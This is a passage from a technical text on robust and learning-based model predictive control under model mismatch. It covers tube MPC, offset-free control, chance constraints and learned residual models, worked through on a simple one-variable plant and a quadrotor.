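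If a disturbance adds 0.001 to $x_1$ at every step, the plant is at (0.001, 1) after the first step instead of (0, 1). Since $x_1$ is not zero, the controller again applies $u = 1$, and the next state is again about (0.001, 1). The squared distance from the target grows by a millionth per step indefinitely. A smaller disturbance slows this growth but does not stop it.

The optimal cost is $|x|^2$ when $x_1$ is exactly zero and $2|x|^2$ everywhere else. The stability proof relies on the plant landing exactly on the line $x_1 = 0$, and any disturbance pushes it off that line. The theorem of Allan and colleagues does not apply because the terminal set is a single point, which has no interior. A three-step horizon removes the problem because it gives the controller time to shrink $x_2$ first, and the plant stays within a few thousandths of the target.

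The equations of this plant are continuous, but the controller's choice of input is discontinuous. Teel writes in *Discrete Time Receding Horizon Optimal Control* that predictive control often produces such feedback. Allan and colleagues credit the 2004 paper with showing that nominal controllers are robust for linear plants with quadratic costs and linear inequality constraints.

### Reaching the target despite a wrong model

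Input-to-state stability guarantees only that the state ends up within some distance of the target, which depends on the size of the disturbance. This is the best we can expect when the disturbance is constant. But the effect of the error in $a$ is proportional to the state, so it shrinks as the state approaches zero. Near the target, the plant with $a = 1.3$ follows $x_{\text{next}} = 0.541x$ and converges to zero. If we treated the error as a disturbance of at most 0.2, its value at the starting state of 2, we could conclude only that the state ends up near zero.

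Kuntz and Rawlings (2024), in *Beyond inherent robustness*, call convergence to the target itself "strong" stability and prove it for sufficiently small mismatch under these conditions:

- the target remains a steady state of the plant despite the mismatch, with the same input;
- the dynamics are continuously differentiable in the state and the input;
- the stage and terminal costs are quadratic;
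- the terminal set and terminal cost satisfy the usual conditions for the model.

The first two conditions make the prediction error at most proportional to the distance from the target. Its effect on $V$ is then at most proportional to the squared distance, and the guaranteed decrease of $V$ is also proportional to the squared distance. If the mismatch is small enough, the decrease exceeds the error's effect at every distance. With other costs, the decrease can shrink faster than the error's effect as the plant nears the target, and Kuntz and Rawlings construct a non-differentiable plant that stays near its target without converging. They allow limits on the input but not on the state, because a nominal controller cannot guarantee that its optimization problem stays feasible under state limits.

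A controller can tolerate a large difference between the plant and its model. In the introductory example, the plant is $x_{\text{next}} = x + (1+\theta)u$, and the controller assumes $\theta = 0$ and applies $u = -0.6x$, clipped at ±1. Near the target, each step multiplies the state by $1 - 0.6(1+\theta)$. The magnitude of this factor is below 1 for $\theta$ between −1 and 7/3, so the state converges even if the input is more than three times as strong as the model assumes. Beyond 7/3, the plant overshoots and keeps oscillating, although the cap on the input keeps the oscillation bounded. Below −1, the input acts in the wrong direction and the state diverges.

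In the plant with the unknown growth factor, the two-step controller makes small deviations die out for any $a$ below 1.759, but at that value the edge of recovery has shrunk to 1.32. An engineer who knows only which values of $a$ the controller tolerates near the target therefore knows little about how far away the plant can start and still recover.

Lin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness in Nonlinear Optimal Control*, give an inequality for how much error is acceptable. They consider a controller that works in continuous time with an infinite horizon. The error in the predicted rate of change is at most $c_1|x| + c_2|u|$, the running cost is at least $\alpha_1|x|^2 + \alpha_2|u|^2$, and the gradient of the model's optimal cost is at most $L|x|$. The controller stabilises the plant if

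$$c_1 L + \frac{c_2^2 L^2}{4\alpha_2} < \alpha_1.$$

An engineer who has a trustworthy bound on the error can check this without knowing the plant. The test is conservative. For the model $\dot{x} = 0.2x + u$ with cost $x^2 + u^2$, it guarantees stability only for errors in the growth rate of up to 0.41, although the controller stabilizes the plant for any error below 1.02.

### Longer horizons, discounting and certainty equivalence

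A longer plan gives prediction errors more time to accumulate, so many older robustness bounds get worse as the horizon grows. Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues (2026) remove this dependence in *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch*. They measure the mismatch by the largest value of $|f(x,u) - g(x,u)|/(|x|+|u|)$, where $f$ is the model and $g$ the plant. For growth factors of 1.2 and 1.3, this value is 0.1. It is finite only if the model is exact at the target, so the target must again remain a steady state.

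The argument splits a long plan into early and later steps. It bounds the accumulated error directly over the early steps. By the later steps, a good plan has brought the model close to the target, so little cost remains for the error to change. The argument requires that the model can be steered to the target from every state considered, at a cost at most proportional to the squared distance from the target. In the one-number plant, this requirement excludes states close to 5.

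The results also cover discounting, which multiplies the cost of each later step by another factor $\gamma$ below 1. Discounting reduces the weight of distant, inaccurate predictions, and Moldenhauer and colleagues show that it can increase the mismatch that their proof tolerates. Too much discounting, however, gives later costs so little weight that the feedback can be too weak to stabilize the plant. If $\gamma$ is 0.2 in the one-number plant and the horizon is infinite, the best feedback near the target is $u = -0.247x$. The model then converges by a factor of 0.953 per step, while the plant with $a = 1.3$ diverges by about 5% per step.

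All these controllers plan as if their model were exact, an approach known as certainty equivalence. *Certainty-Equivalence Model Predictive Control* (Liu, Shi and De Schutter, 2024) bounds the ratio of such a controller's cost to that of a controller that knows the true parameters and plans over an infinite horizon. The bound depends on the parameter error and the planning horizon. With a perfect model the analysis favours longer horizons, but under mismatch the bound can be best at an intermediate one. In the one-number plant, close to the target, the two-step controller with the wrong $a$ incurs a total cost only 3.4% above the best possible for $a = 1.3$.

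Even a controller with the true parameter would fail from $x = 4$. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the plant starts in a state from which recovery is possible, but they do not say how to find those states without knowing the plant. This is a serious gap for a supervisor, because under the wrong model the edge of the recoverable region is at 5, so $x = 4$ appears safe. *Certainty-equivalent adaptive MPC for uncertain nonlinear systems* (2026) extends the approach to controllers that update their model while running.

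The same kind of proof works for models fitted to data. *Data-driven Model Predictive Control* (2025) proves asymptotic stability without terminal conditions for such an approximate model. *Koopman operator theory* (2026) reviews methods that represent nonlinear dynamics by simpler equations in more variables, and reports similar results when the model's error is proportional to the distance from the target. Moldenhauer and colleagues add that such an error bound holds only in the region with enough data.

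### Acting on estimated states

So far the controller has measured the whole state. Kalman showed in 1964 that a linear quadratic regulator then has guaranteed stability margins, so it tolerates certain errors in the strength and timing of its input. In practice, an observer often has to estimate part of the state. If the disturbances and sensor errors are Gaussian noise, the best linear design combines the regulator with an optimal observer, the Kalman filter. Each part is optimal and stable by itself. The combination is also optimal and stable if the model is exact, but Doyle proved in 1978 that it has no guaranteed stability margins.

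A plant of the kind Doyle considered has two state variables,

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_2 + m\,u,$$

and a noisy sensor for $x_1$ only. The model assumes $m = 1$. Let the running cost be $60(x_1+x_2)^2 + u^2$, and let noise of intensity 60 push both variables equally, with sensor noise of intensity 1. The optimal feedback is then $u = -10(x_1 + x_2)$, and the optimal observer corrects both estimates by 10 times the difference between the actual and the predicted reading.

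If the controller could measure both variables, the loop would be stable for every $m$ above 0.2. With the observer, the loop can be stable only if $1 + 100(1-m) > 0$, where 100 is the product of the two gains of 10. The plant therefore diverges if the input is 1% stronger than the model assumes. If the designer penalises the state more heavily or assumes stronger noise, the gains grow and the margin shrinks towards zero.

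Kuntz and Rawlings note that the margin of a given linear design is never exactly zero. Doyle showed that no minimum margin holds for all designs, so an engineer has to check the margin of each one. Doyle's result matters for receding-horizon control because the controller applies exactly the LQR feedback when its terminal cost is the LQR's cost and no limit is active.

Cautious controllers can do better on stable plants. In *The inherent robustness of constrained linear model predictive control*, Heath and Wills show that a linear predictive controller is robustly stable if the plant settles by itself, zero input is always permitted, and the objective function penalises inputs heavily enough. The result holds for any horizon, including when the controller uses estimated states. It does not cover plants that diverge without control, like the one above.

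### Removing a steady offset

The guarantees of convergence to the target assumed that the model gives the correct input for staying there. Suppose an operator wants to hold the one-number plant at $x = 1$. According to the model, this takes an input of −0.2, but with $a = 1.3$ it takes −0.3. Under the controller $u = -0.2 - 0.759(x-1)$, the plant therefore settles at $x = 1.22$ instead of 1.

Offset-free control adds a fictitious constant disturbance $d$ to the model,

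$$x_{\text{next}} = 1.2x + u + d, \qquad d_{\text{next}} = d,$$

and an observer estimates $d$ from the prediction errors. Kuntz and Rawlings (2024), in *Offset-free model predictive control*, describe the other two parts of the method. A target calculation finds the state and input that hold the plant at the operator's setpoint for the current estimate of $d$, and the regulator steers the plant there. At $x = 1$ the wrong parameter has the same effect as a push of 0.1. Once the observer has found $d = 0.1$, the target calculation returns an input of −0.3 and the offset disappears. The cause of the error doesn't matter, since an actual push of 0.1 would lead to the same correction.

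With several sensors, the readings must contain enough information to distinguish the disturbances from the state. *Model-plant mismatch learning offset-free model predictive control* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard condition for linear models, which allows no more estimated disturbances than measured outputs.

The estimate of $d$ is correct only for the state in which the plant has settled. If the operator moves the setpoint from 1 to 2, the correct value of $d$ rises from 0.1 to 0.2. With an observer that corrects $d$ by half of each prediction error, the estimate lags behind this change, and the plant overshoots to 2.04 before returning to 2. Son and colleagues identify this lag as the method's main weakness during setpoint changes. If 2 were also a safety limit, the plant would have crossed it, even though its final value is correct.

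Estimating the error doesn't raise the limit on the input either. From $x = 4$, one step reveals the error, but the controller is already using its full input. It also can't hold the plant at 3.5. The model predicts that this takes an input of −0.7, but it actually takes −1.05, which exceeds the limit.

For two decades, the theory also lacked a general proof that nonlinear plants settle. It assumed that they do and proved that they then settle without offset. Kuntz and Rawlings present the first general proof that they settle. The proof requires small mismatch, quadratic costs, differentiable dynamics and a reliable observer, and the offset vanishes only if setpoints and disturbances eventually stop changing. Kuntz and Rawlings also keep the target a small distance inside the output limits and treat those limits as soft during the approach. To guarantee hard limits along the whole path, a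 designer needs an explicit bound on the model error, which can be used to compute a tube around the plan.

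## How can a controller allow for a known bound on its model's error?

Suppose an engineer cannot determine the growth factor of the one-number plant exactly but can show that it lies between 1.1 and 1.3. The plant must stay within $|x| \le 2$. As long as it does, the model with $a = 1.2$ mispredicts the next state by at most 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so the plant follows

$$x_{\text{next}} = 1.2x + u + w, \qquad |w| \le 0.2,$$

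where $w$ is the prediction error. A robust controller accepts a plan only if the limits hold for every sequence of errors that this bound permits.

### Planning for the worst case

Min-max MPC looks for the inputs with the lowest cost when the errors are as unfavourable as possible:

$$\min_{u}\;\max_{w}\; J(x,u,w), \quad \text{with all limits met for every permitted } w.$$

If the plan is a fixed list of inputs, the errors accumulate, and each one grows by a fifth per step. After $k$ steps the plant can be $1.2^k - 1$ away from its predicted state, which is 0.2 after one step, 1.07 after four and 2.58 after seven. A band of ±2.58 does not fit between −2 and 2, so no seven-step plan of this kind is feasible from any starting state, even zero. The plant is easy to keep within its limits, but the fixed list fails because it doesn't allow for the controller measuring the state again and reacting.

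A better plan includes those reactions, with a separate input for each sequence of errors that may have occurred. For a linear plant with convex costs and limits, the plan only has to consider the extreme errors, here +0.2 and −0.2. A plan of $N$ steps has $2^N$ sequences of these extremes, which is 1,024 for ten steps and over a million for twenty. If errors affect three state variables independently, ten steps give more than a billion sequences. The controller in *Reducing the computational effort of min-max model predictive control* (2020) has stabilising feedback built in but still includes an inequality for each extreme sequence. Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2004) judged constrained min-max problems generally too demanding for practical use, and most of the approximations they knew of came from research on robust MPC.

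### Tube MPC step by step

Tube MPC avoids the branching by fixing the reaction in advance and optimising only the path. For the one-number plant, the design has four parts.

1. The nominal plan is a path $z$ that follows the model without any error, $z_{\text{next}} = 1.2z + v$, where $v$ is the planned input.

2. The correcting feedback pulls the plant towards the path. The controller applies $u = v - 0.7(x - z)$.

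3. The invariant error set contains every deviation that can arise. Subtracting the plan from the plant gives $e_{\text{next}} = 0.5e + w$ for the deviation $e = x - z$. If $|e|$ is at most 0.4, the next deviation is at most 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.4, so it never leaves the interval from −0.4 to 0.4. This interval, carried along the path, is the tube.

4. The tightened constraints leave room for the tube. The plan must keep $|z| \le 2 - 0.4 = 1.6$. The correction can use up to 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 of the input, so the plan must keep $|v| \le 0.72$.

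The error bound of 0.2 relies on $|x| \le 2$, which the design also has to guarantee. This isn't circular, because the limit at each step follows from the limit at the step before. If $|x| \le 2$ now, the error is at most 0.2, so the next deviation is at most 0.4 and the limit holds at the next step too.

If $x = 2$ and the true growth factor is 1.3, the controller can start its plan at $z = 1.6$ and use a planned input of $v = -0.72$ for three steps, which takes the planned state through 1.2 and 0.72 to 0.14. The plant goes from 2 to 1.6, 1.08 and 0.43, staying within 0.4 of the planned path. The controller uses the full input for the first two steps.

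The terminal set must also satisfy the tightened limits. Under the rule $v = -0.7z$, it can extend to about 1.03, compared with 1.4 in the nominal design. A two-step plan reaches the set from every permitted state.

Recursive feasibility now holds despite the model error. At the next step the plant is within 0.4 of the old plan's second state, so the shifted old plan, started from that state, still meets every condition. The controller may also find a better starting point for the path. *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances* (2005) made the plan's initial state a free variable, and in that formulation the value function is zero throughout the invariant set. In the one-number plant, once $|x|$ is below 0.4, the controller can set both $z$ and $v$ to zero and apply only the correction. In general, the state is guaranteed to converge to the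 invariant set, but not to zero.

The optimiser never enumerates possible error sequences. Rakovic and Mayne (2005) found that for linear plants the problem it solves online is only slightly more complex than in ordinary model predictive control.

### When the error is too large for the tube

If the growth factor may be off by 0.4, the error can reach 0.8 and the deviation 1.6. The plan would have to stay within $|z| \le 0.4$, which is possible, but the correction could need an input of 1.12, which exceeds the cap of 1, so no plan is admissible. With this correction, no input is left for the plan once the parameter error can reach about 0.36.

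A stronger correction helps a little. With $u = v - 1.2(x - z)$, the deviation at each step equals the latest error. An error of 0.4 in $a$ leaves $|z| \le 1.2$ and $|v| \le 0.04$, so plans exist, but the path can return to zero only from within 0.2 of zero. A gain of 1.2 also made the plant with delayed inputs oscillate.

The plant can still be controlled, even though the tube calculation finds no plan. The rule $u = -0.7x$ brings $x$ back from 1 toward zero even if $a$ is 1.6, in which case $x$ shrinks by a tenth per step. The calculation fails because it allows for an error of up to 0.8 everywhere, although an error that large can occur only at the limit, $|x| = 2$.

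### Tubes for nonlinear plants

In a linear plant, the deviation from the path evolves in the same way wherever the path runs. A nonlinear plant has no such property, so the designer needs another reason why deviations shrink. Köhler, Soloperto and colleagues (2019), in *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems*, use incremental stabilisability: some feedback can pull any two nearby trajectories of the model together. They measure the gap between the trajectories with an incremental Lyapunov function $V_\delta$, and the feedback must achieve

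$$V_\delta(x_{\text{next}}, z_{\text{next}}) \le \rho^2\, V_\delta(x,z), \qquad \rho < 1.$$

If an error adds at most $\bar w$ to the gap at each step, the tube's radius follows $s_{k+1} = \rho s_k + \bar w$. The plan starts at the measured state, so the radius starts at zero. For the one-number plant, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\bar w = 0.2$ give radii of 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and so on towards 0.4. The controller tightens each limit in proportion to the radius at that step.

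With these numbers, one feasible plan also leads to another. If the feedback counteracts an error of 0.2 now, the rest of the path shifts by 0.2, then 0.1, then 0.05. The limits on those planned states relax by the same amounts because each state is now one step closer, so the shifted path still meets them. The proof needs the feedback to exist, but the controller never computes it. The controller applies the first planned input, and the designer supplies only $\rho$ and a few other constants.

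Köhler and colleagues tested the design on a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables that had to hover near a position limit under bounded disturbances. With a constant error bound, the online problem took no more computation than nominal MPC. According to published timings, a method that computes the tube online takes 81.6 milliseconds per step instead of 0.159, about 500 times as long, although it can be less conservative. A cruder method, like the fixed list of inputs above, uses no correcting feedback. It bounds how fast the dynamics can drive two states apart, and its tube outgrew the limits after three steps. A ten-step plan would have required disturbances 99% smaller.

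### Error bounds that vary with the state

In the one-number plant, the prediction error is at most a fixed fraction of $|x|$, and $|x|$ is at most $|z| + s$. For a parameter error of 0.4, the tube radius then follows

$$s_{\text{next}} = 0.5s + 0.4(|z| + s) = 0.9s + 0.4|z|.$$

From $x = 1$, the controller can plan inputs of −1 and −0.24, which take the path to 0.2 and then to zero. The tube widens to 0.44 and then shrinks by a tenth per step. This plan meets all the limits, whereas a constant bound left no admissible plan for the same correction and parameter error. The optimiser's choice of path now affects the size of the uncertainty, because a path closer to zero has a narrower tube.

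Köhler and colleagues also ran this comparison on the quadrotor, with two parameters uncertain by ±10%. With the state-dependent tube, the controller found a safe path and took about 4.5 times as long to compute it as nominal MPC. To use a constant bound, they would have had to cut either the parameter uncertainty or the permitted angles and inputs by 85%. The manoeuvres planned with the state-dependent tube were gentler than those in the test without parameter uncertainty, with peak angles and inputs 30 to 70% lower.

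Lopez, Slotine and How (2019), in *Dynamic Tube MPC for Nonlinear Systems*, plan paths between obstacles for a flying vehicle whose drag is uncertain. The error grows with the square of the speed, so the planned flight is slow in narrow gaps and fast in the open. When they used a constant bound instead, the tube was so wide that the optimiser found no path through the same obstacles from the same initial guess. Their method can also vary the strength of the correction along the path. They tested this separately with a known model, and the vehicle stayed inside the tube in simulations of 1,000 random disturbance profiles. The method requires disturbances to act through the same channels as the inputs, so that the controller can oppose them directly.

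Other errors depend on the past. Suppose again that inputs reach the one-number plant a step late. The prediction error is then the previous input minus the current one, which can be as large as 2. A constant bound of 2 rules out every plan, but the error is small whenever the input changes slowly. Schwenkel, Köhler and colleagues (2021), in *Model predictive control for linear uncertain systems using integral quadratic constraints*, handle delays and other omitted dynamics for linear models. They describe the omitted dynamics by an inequality relating their input and output, and derive a tube whose size depends on how strongly the plan excites those dynamics.

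### Optimising the correction together with the plan

A correction fixed in advance may be too weak near a limit or use more input than needed elsewhere. Optimising the feedback gains directly is hard because each gain multiplies a state that already depends on earlier gains. Disturbance feedback avoids these products by writing each planned input as a nominal value plus a weighted sum of past disturbances, which the controller can work out from its measurements. For a linear model, the future states are then linear in the weights, and the optimisation problem becomes convex.

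Leeman, Köhler and Zeilinger (2025) extend this to nonlinear plants in *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback*. They linearise the model along the planned path and treat the linearisation error as a further disturbance. The bound on this error grows with the square of the tube's radius, so the optimiser chooses the path, the correction and the radius together. They prove that, with a suitable terminal set, the limits hold, the planning problem stays feasible and the loop is input-to-state stable.

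Leeman and colleagues tested their method on a simulated rocket landing with 17 state variables, 4 inputs and a 15-step plan. Each control update took about 20 milliseconds on a laptop, within the 50-millisecond sampling time. A controller with soft constraints oscillated and broke safety limits on the same task. However, their rocket controller leaves out the curvature part of the error bound and the terminal constraints, which they acknowledge relaxes some of the guarantees. They ran the full formulation on a smaller system, a pole balanced on a cart, with a general-purpose solver that became extremely slow.

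### Limits that hold with a stated probability

Worst-case planning gives an error that almost never occurs the same weight as a common one. Probabilistic constraints, also called chance constraints, avoid this by setting a required probability $p$ for each limit. Schlüter and Allgöwer (2019), in *A Constraint-Tightening Approach to Nonlinear Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, adapt the tube of Köhler and colleagues to this. They keep the worst-case radius for all earlier errors and replace only the most recent error with one that is large enough with probability $p$:

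$$s^{p}_{k+1} = \rho\, s_k + w^{p}.$$

Suppose the error in the one-number plant stays within 0.1 in 80% of steps and never exceeds 0.2. To meet the state limit with 80% probability, the plan has to leave a margin of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3, so it may go up to 1.7 instead of 1.6. Schlüter and Allgöwer simulated a voltage converter whose power limit had to hold with 80% probability. The limit held in 95% of 14,000 steps, which they call rather conservative.

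The chance constraint's guarantee covers each limit separately, one step ahead. If violations were independent, a limit that holds with 99% probability at each step would hold throughout 100 steps with only 37% probability. Two limits that each hold with 95% probability might hold together only 90% of the time. The chance constraint also doesn't limit the size of a violation, so the design needs a separate hard limit wherever a single large violation would be irreversible.

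The method assumes that errors are bounded, follow a known distribution, and are independent from one step to the next. A growth factor that is permanently wrong does not fit these assumptions. If 80% of the plants from a factory meet a limit at every step and 20% never do, the limit is met 80% of the time on average, but that average does not hold for each plant.

Scenario methods draw random samples of the parameters and disturbances and look for a plan that works for all of them. Calafiore and Fagiano (2012), in *Robust Model Predictive Control via Scenario Optimization*, guarantee the limits at each step with a chosen probability for linear plants, and the computational complexity does not depend on how many uncertain quantities there are. The number of samples can still be large. *Scenario-based Stochastic MPC for systems with uncertain dynamics* (2022) gives the sufficient number as

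$$\frac{2}{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2}\left(d + \ln\frac{1}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ express the tolerated violation probabilities, $\beta$ the tolerated risk of an unrepresentative sample, and $d$ the number of optimisation variables. For a ten-step plan with one state and one input, $d$ is 55. With both $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 and $\beta$ at one in a million, this comes to about 13,800 scenarios. The paper's own example performed well with far fewer, but then the theorem does not apply. *Learning-enabled Acceleration of Scenario-based Model Predictive Control* (2026) still names the growth of the problem with scenarios, horizon and dimension as the reason for splitting it into parallel parts.

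### What supports the bound

All the worst-case proofs assume a bound on the model's error without verifying it. Suppose the engineer designs for growth factors from 1.1 to 1.3, but the true factor is 1.6. At $x = 1.8$ the controller finds an admissible plan. Even with the strongest input, the plant moves to 1.88, where the controller again finds an admissible plan, and then to 2.01, which is past the limit. The first step reveals the mistake, since the model predicted 1.16 and the error of 0.72 far exceeds the permitted 0.2. But this is too late, because a plant with this growth factor can recover only from deviations below 1.67.

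Some bounds are well supported by physical measurements, such as the heaviest payload a robot will carry or a vehicle's drag over its range of speeds. Other bounds are estimated from samples. Leeman and colleagues obtained the curvature constant for the cart and pole by sampling the permitted states, which can miss the largest value. If the error stays within the bound for a thousand independent test steps, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it exceeds the bound in fewer than about 0.3% of steps under the same conditions. At that rate, a run of a thousand steps would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one breach. A controller that estimates the bound from its own operating data has the same problem. For a language model, it is unclear whether a useful bound exists.

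A bound that is too large may also leave the controller with no admissible plan. The engineer can then get one by assuming a slightly smaller error, even though the plant has not changed. Anyone who relies on the resulting guarantee therefore needs to see how the engineer chose the bound and under which operating conditions it was tested.

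## Can a controller learn the missing dynamics while it operates?

A loose error bound widens the tube and leaves the controller less room to act, even when the true error is small. Each new measurement gives some information about the true error, which the controller can use to tighten the bound or improve its predictions. These two uses have quite different guarantees.

### Ruling out parameters

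The one-number plant has a growth factor between 1.1 and 1.3, and an outside push of at most 0.05 acts on it at each step. Suppose an input of −0.7 takes the state from $x = 1$ to 0.58. The growth factor must then lie within 0.05 of 1.28. It was already known to be at most 1.30, so its range shrinks to 1.23 to 1.30. For $|x| \le 2$, the largest prediction error drops from 0.25 to 0.12. If the engineer retunes the correcting feedback so that deviations still halve at each step, the half-width of the tube drops from 0.5 to 0.24.

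This is set-membership estimation. Petrenz, Köhler and Borrelli (2025), in *Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems*, apply it to linear plants with several unknown parameters $\theta$. Each measurement leaves only the parameters in

$$\Delta_t = \{\theta : x_t - A_\theta x_{t-1} - B_\theta u_{t-1} \in \mathbb{D}\},$$

where $\mathbb{D}$ contains all disturbances considered possible. The exact intersection of these sets can acquire new edges with every measurement, so the controller encloses the recent ones in a box, which takes two small linear programs per parameter. The box never grows and always contains the true parameters, and the proof of recursive feasibility relies on both properties. Petrenz and colleagues also let the controller reuse the tubes it predicted in earlier runs of the same task as its terminal set. In their simulation of a mass on a spring, this allowed a shorter horizon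 and so less computation.

The method needs an equation of the right form, constant parameters and a correct bound on the disturbance. Suppose the design assumes that the disturbance is at most 0.05, but it can reach 0.1. If the true growth factor is 1.2, the plant's state may go from 1 to 0.6, and the controller then calculates that the factor is at least 1.25, which permanently rules out the true value. Later measurements may contradict the remaining range and reveal the mistake, but until then the controller uses a tube that is too narrow.

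### Learning the residual

If the form of the missing dynamics is unknown, the controller can learn the residual, the difference between the measured next state and the nominal model's prediction. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reviews two common ways to do this.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The engineer chooses a kernel $\kappa$, a formula for how strongly the residuals at two points are correlated. Given measured residuals $r$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the prediction at a new point $z$ has mean and variance

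$$\mu(z) = k_z^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} r, \qquad s^2(z) = \kappa(z,z) - k_z^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_z,$$

where $K$ holds the kernel values between data points and $k_z$ those between the data and $z$. Far from the data, the mean returns to zero and the variance to its initial value.

The predicted variance is reliable only if the kernel suits the residual. In the one-number plant with a true growth factor of 1.3 and a model that uses 1.2, the residual is $0.1x$. Suppose the controller has a single, almost noise-free measurement at $x = 1$, and the kernel starts from a standard deviation of 0.2. If correlations fade over a distance of about 1, the prediction at $x = 3$ is 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The true residual, 0.3, is about 1.5 standard deviations away. If the engineer instead assumes that correlations fade over a distance of 10, the prediction is 0.10 with a standard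 deviation of 0.04, and the true residual is five standard deviations away. Both kernels fit the one measurement equally well. When Schoellig and colleagues learn the height of a terrain from measurements with a gap in them, wrong kernel settings also give biased predictions with narrow uncertainty bands.

A neural network can represent more complicated residuals than a Gaussian process and scales better to large data sets, because a Gaussian process's computation typically grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Training reduces the network's mean squared prediction error but gives no variance for its predictions, and Schoellig and colleagues say that reliable uncertainty estimates for such networks remain hard to obtain.

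### One model for safety, another for performance

Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011), in *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, avoid having to trust the learned model. Their controller keeps two:

$$\bar{x}_{\text{next}} = A\bar{x} + Bu, \qquad \tilde{x}_{\text{next}} = A\tilde{x} + Bu + \mathcal{O}_n(\tilde{x},u).$$

The left model is fixed, and the engineer supplies a set $\mathcal{W}$ that contains all its possible errors. The right model adds a learned correction $\mathcal{O}_n$, which may come from any statistical method and may change at every step $n$. The controller runs the same planned inputs through both models. It computes the cost from the learned model's states and checks the fixed model's states against the tube-tightened limits and the terminal set.

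The guarantee holds even if the learned model is bad, because the proof doesn't use that model. As in other tube methods, the shifted old plan remains feasible at the next step. This follows from the fixed model, the set $\mathcal{W}$ and the terminal set alone. The learned model affects only the cost, so it can make the controller choose a poor plan, but only from among plans that are safe for every error in $\mathcal{W}$.

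A one-step version for the one-number plant shows how poor the choice of input can be. The fixed model multiplies the state by 1.2, and its prediction is off by at most 0.2, so the predicted next state must stay within 1.8 to keep the plant within 2. From any state up to 2, some permitted input achieves this. If the learned model wrongly predicts that every deviation vanishes in one step without any input, the controller prefers zero input. But from 1.6 the fixed model predicts 1.92 without input, so the controller has to apply −0.12. If the true factor is 1.3, the plant moves to 1.96, then to 1.996, and keeps approaching the limit of 2 without passing it.

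In a similar test on a real quadrotor, Aswani and colleagues deliberately made the learning algorithm unstable so that it learned wrong corrections, and the controller still kept the quadrotor from crashing. The guarantee covers only the limits, and convergence towards the target requires further conditions, including a small enough learned correction. The guarantee also depends on $\mathcal{W}$, which they suggest computing from the residual errors of the model fit, but those residuals may not include the largest error.

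With this division, however, learning never shrinks the tube. If $\mathcal{W}$ is so large that no admissible plan exists, good data do not help. *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control via Uncertainty Cancellation* (Sinha, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) recovers some of the room lost to the tube. Its controller subtracts from the input the part of the estimated residual that the input can counteract, so the tube has to cover only the remainder. The method assumes that the residual is a weighted sum of known functions with unknown weights.

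*Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance* (Dennstädt, 2026) combines a model-free feedback law, which keeps the tracking error within a prescribed band, with a predictive controller that uses a learned model to reduce the control effort this takes. The feedback law needs only structural assumptions about the plant, but it reacts more strongly as the error approaches the edge of the band. Dennstädt points out that the largest input cannot be calculated in advance without knowledge of the plant. This is a serious restriction for a plant with a firm limit on its input.

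### Average error and largest error

An engineer needs a bound on a learned model's largest error to tighten the tube with it, but training reduces the average error. Suppose a network's error is 0.01 in 99% of states and 0.5 in the other 1%. Its root-mean-square error is 0.05, a quarter of the 0.2 that the tube in the one-number plant allowed for. Its largest error is two and a half times that allowance, and the plant may spend a long time in the states where it occurs.

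In *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) train a network to estimate the unmodelled dynamics of a robot arm by minimising an expected squared error. Their stability proof instead depends on the network's error at the current state, which, multiplied by the gradient of a Lyapunov function $V$, can offset the decrease in $V$. They bound this gradient by roughly 600 for their settings, and call the bound conservative. If the gradient were 600, an error of 0.01 could cancel a decrease of 6.

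If neither the network nor the true residual changes too fast, the errors at data points can be used to bound the error everywhere. If each changes by at most 1 per unit of distance and every state is within 0.1 of a data point, the error anywhere is at most 0.2 larger than at the nearest data point. Covering one state variable between −2 and 2 this closely takes 20 evenly spaced points, and a full grid for ten such variables takes 20^10, or about ten trillion.

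### Good control produces poor data

A controller usually learns least about a plant when the plant is in the state where it should be kept. At $x = 1$, a push of at most 0.05 left the growth factor uncertain by ±0.05. At $x = 0.1$, the same push leaves it uncertain by ±0.5, so the measurement does not narrow the original range of 1.1 to 1.3.

Feedback also makes the input depend on the state, which can prevent the controller from learning their separate effects. Suppose $x_{\text{next}} = ax + bu$, where the growth factor $a$ and the input strength $b$ are both unknown, and the controller always applies $u = -0.7x$. If the state halves at each step, the controller can infer only that $a - 0.7b = 0.5$. However much data it collects, it cannot distinguish $a = 1.2$, $b = 1$ from $a = 1.9$, $b = 2$. This is harmless near the target, where the rule works for both. But if inputs are capped at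 1, the first system can recover from deviations below 5, and the second only from deviations below about 2.2.

The inputs must vary enough to separate such cases. Schoellig and colleagues call a single input signal persistently exciting of order $L$ if no fixed linear relation connects $L$ consecutive values throughout the data. Under $u = -0.7x$ each input is half the previous one, so the input is not persistently exciting of order 2 or higher. For a controllable linear plant with $n$ state variables and no noise, one recording with an input that is persistently exciting of order $L + n$ is enough to reconstruct every possible trajectory of length $L$.

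A controller can add small test inputs to excite the dynamics it needs to learn. Dual control does this systematically by adding a term to the controller's objective that rewards informative inputs. The tests disturb the plant and bring it closer to its limits, so they are riskiest for a plant that diverges without control. Aswani and colleagues prove that their controller approaches one that knows the true dynamics if the data are exciting enough. They leave open how to ensure this excitation, but their safety guarantee does not depend on it.

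### Planners favour optimistic errors

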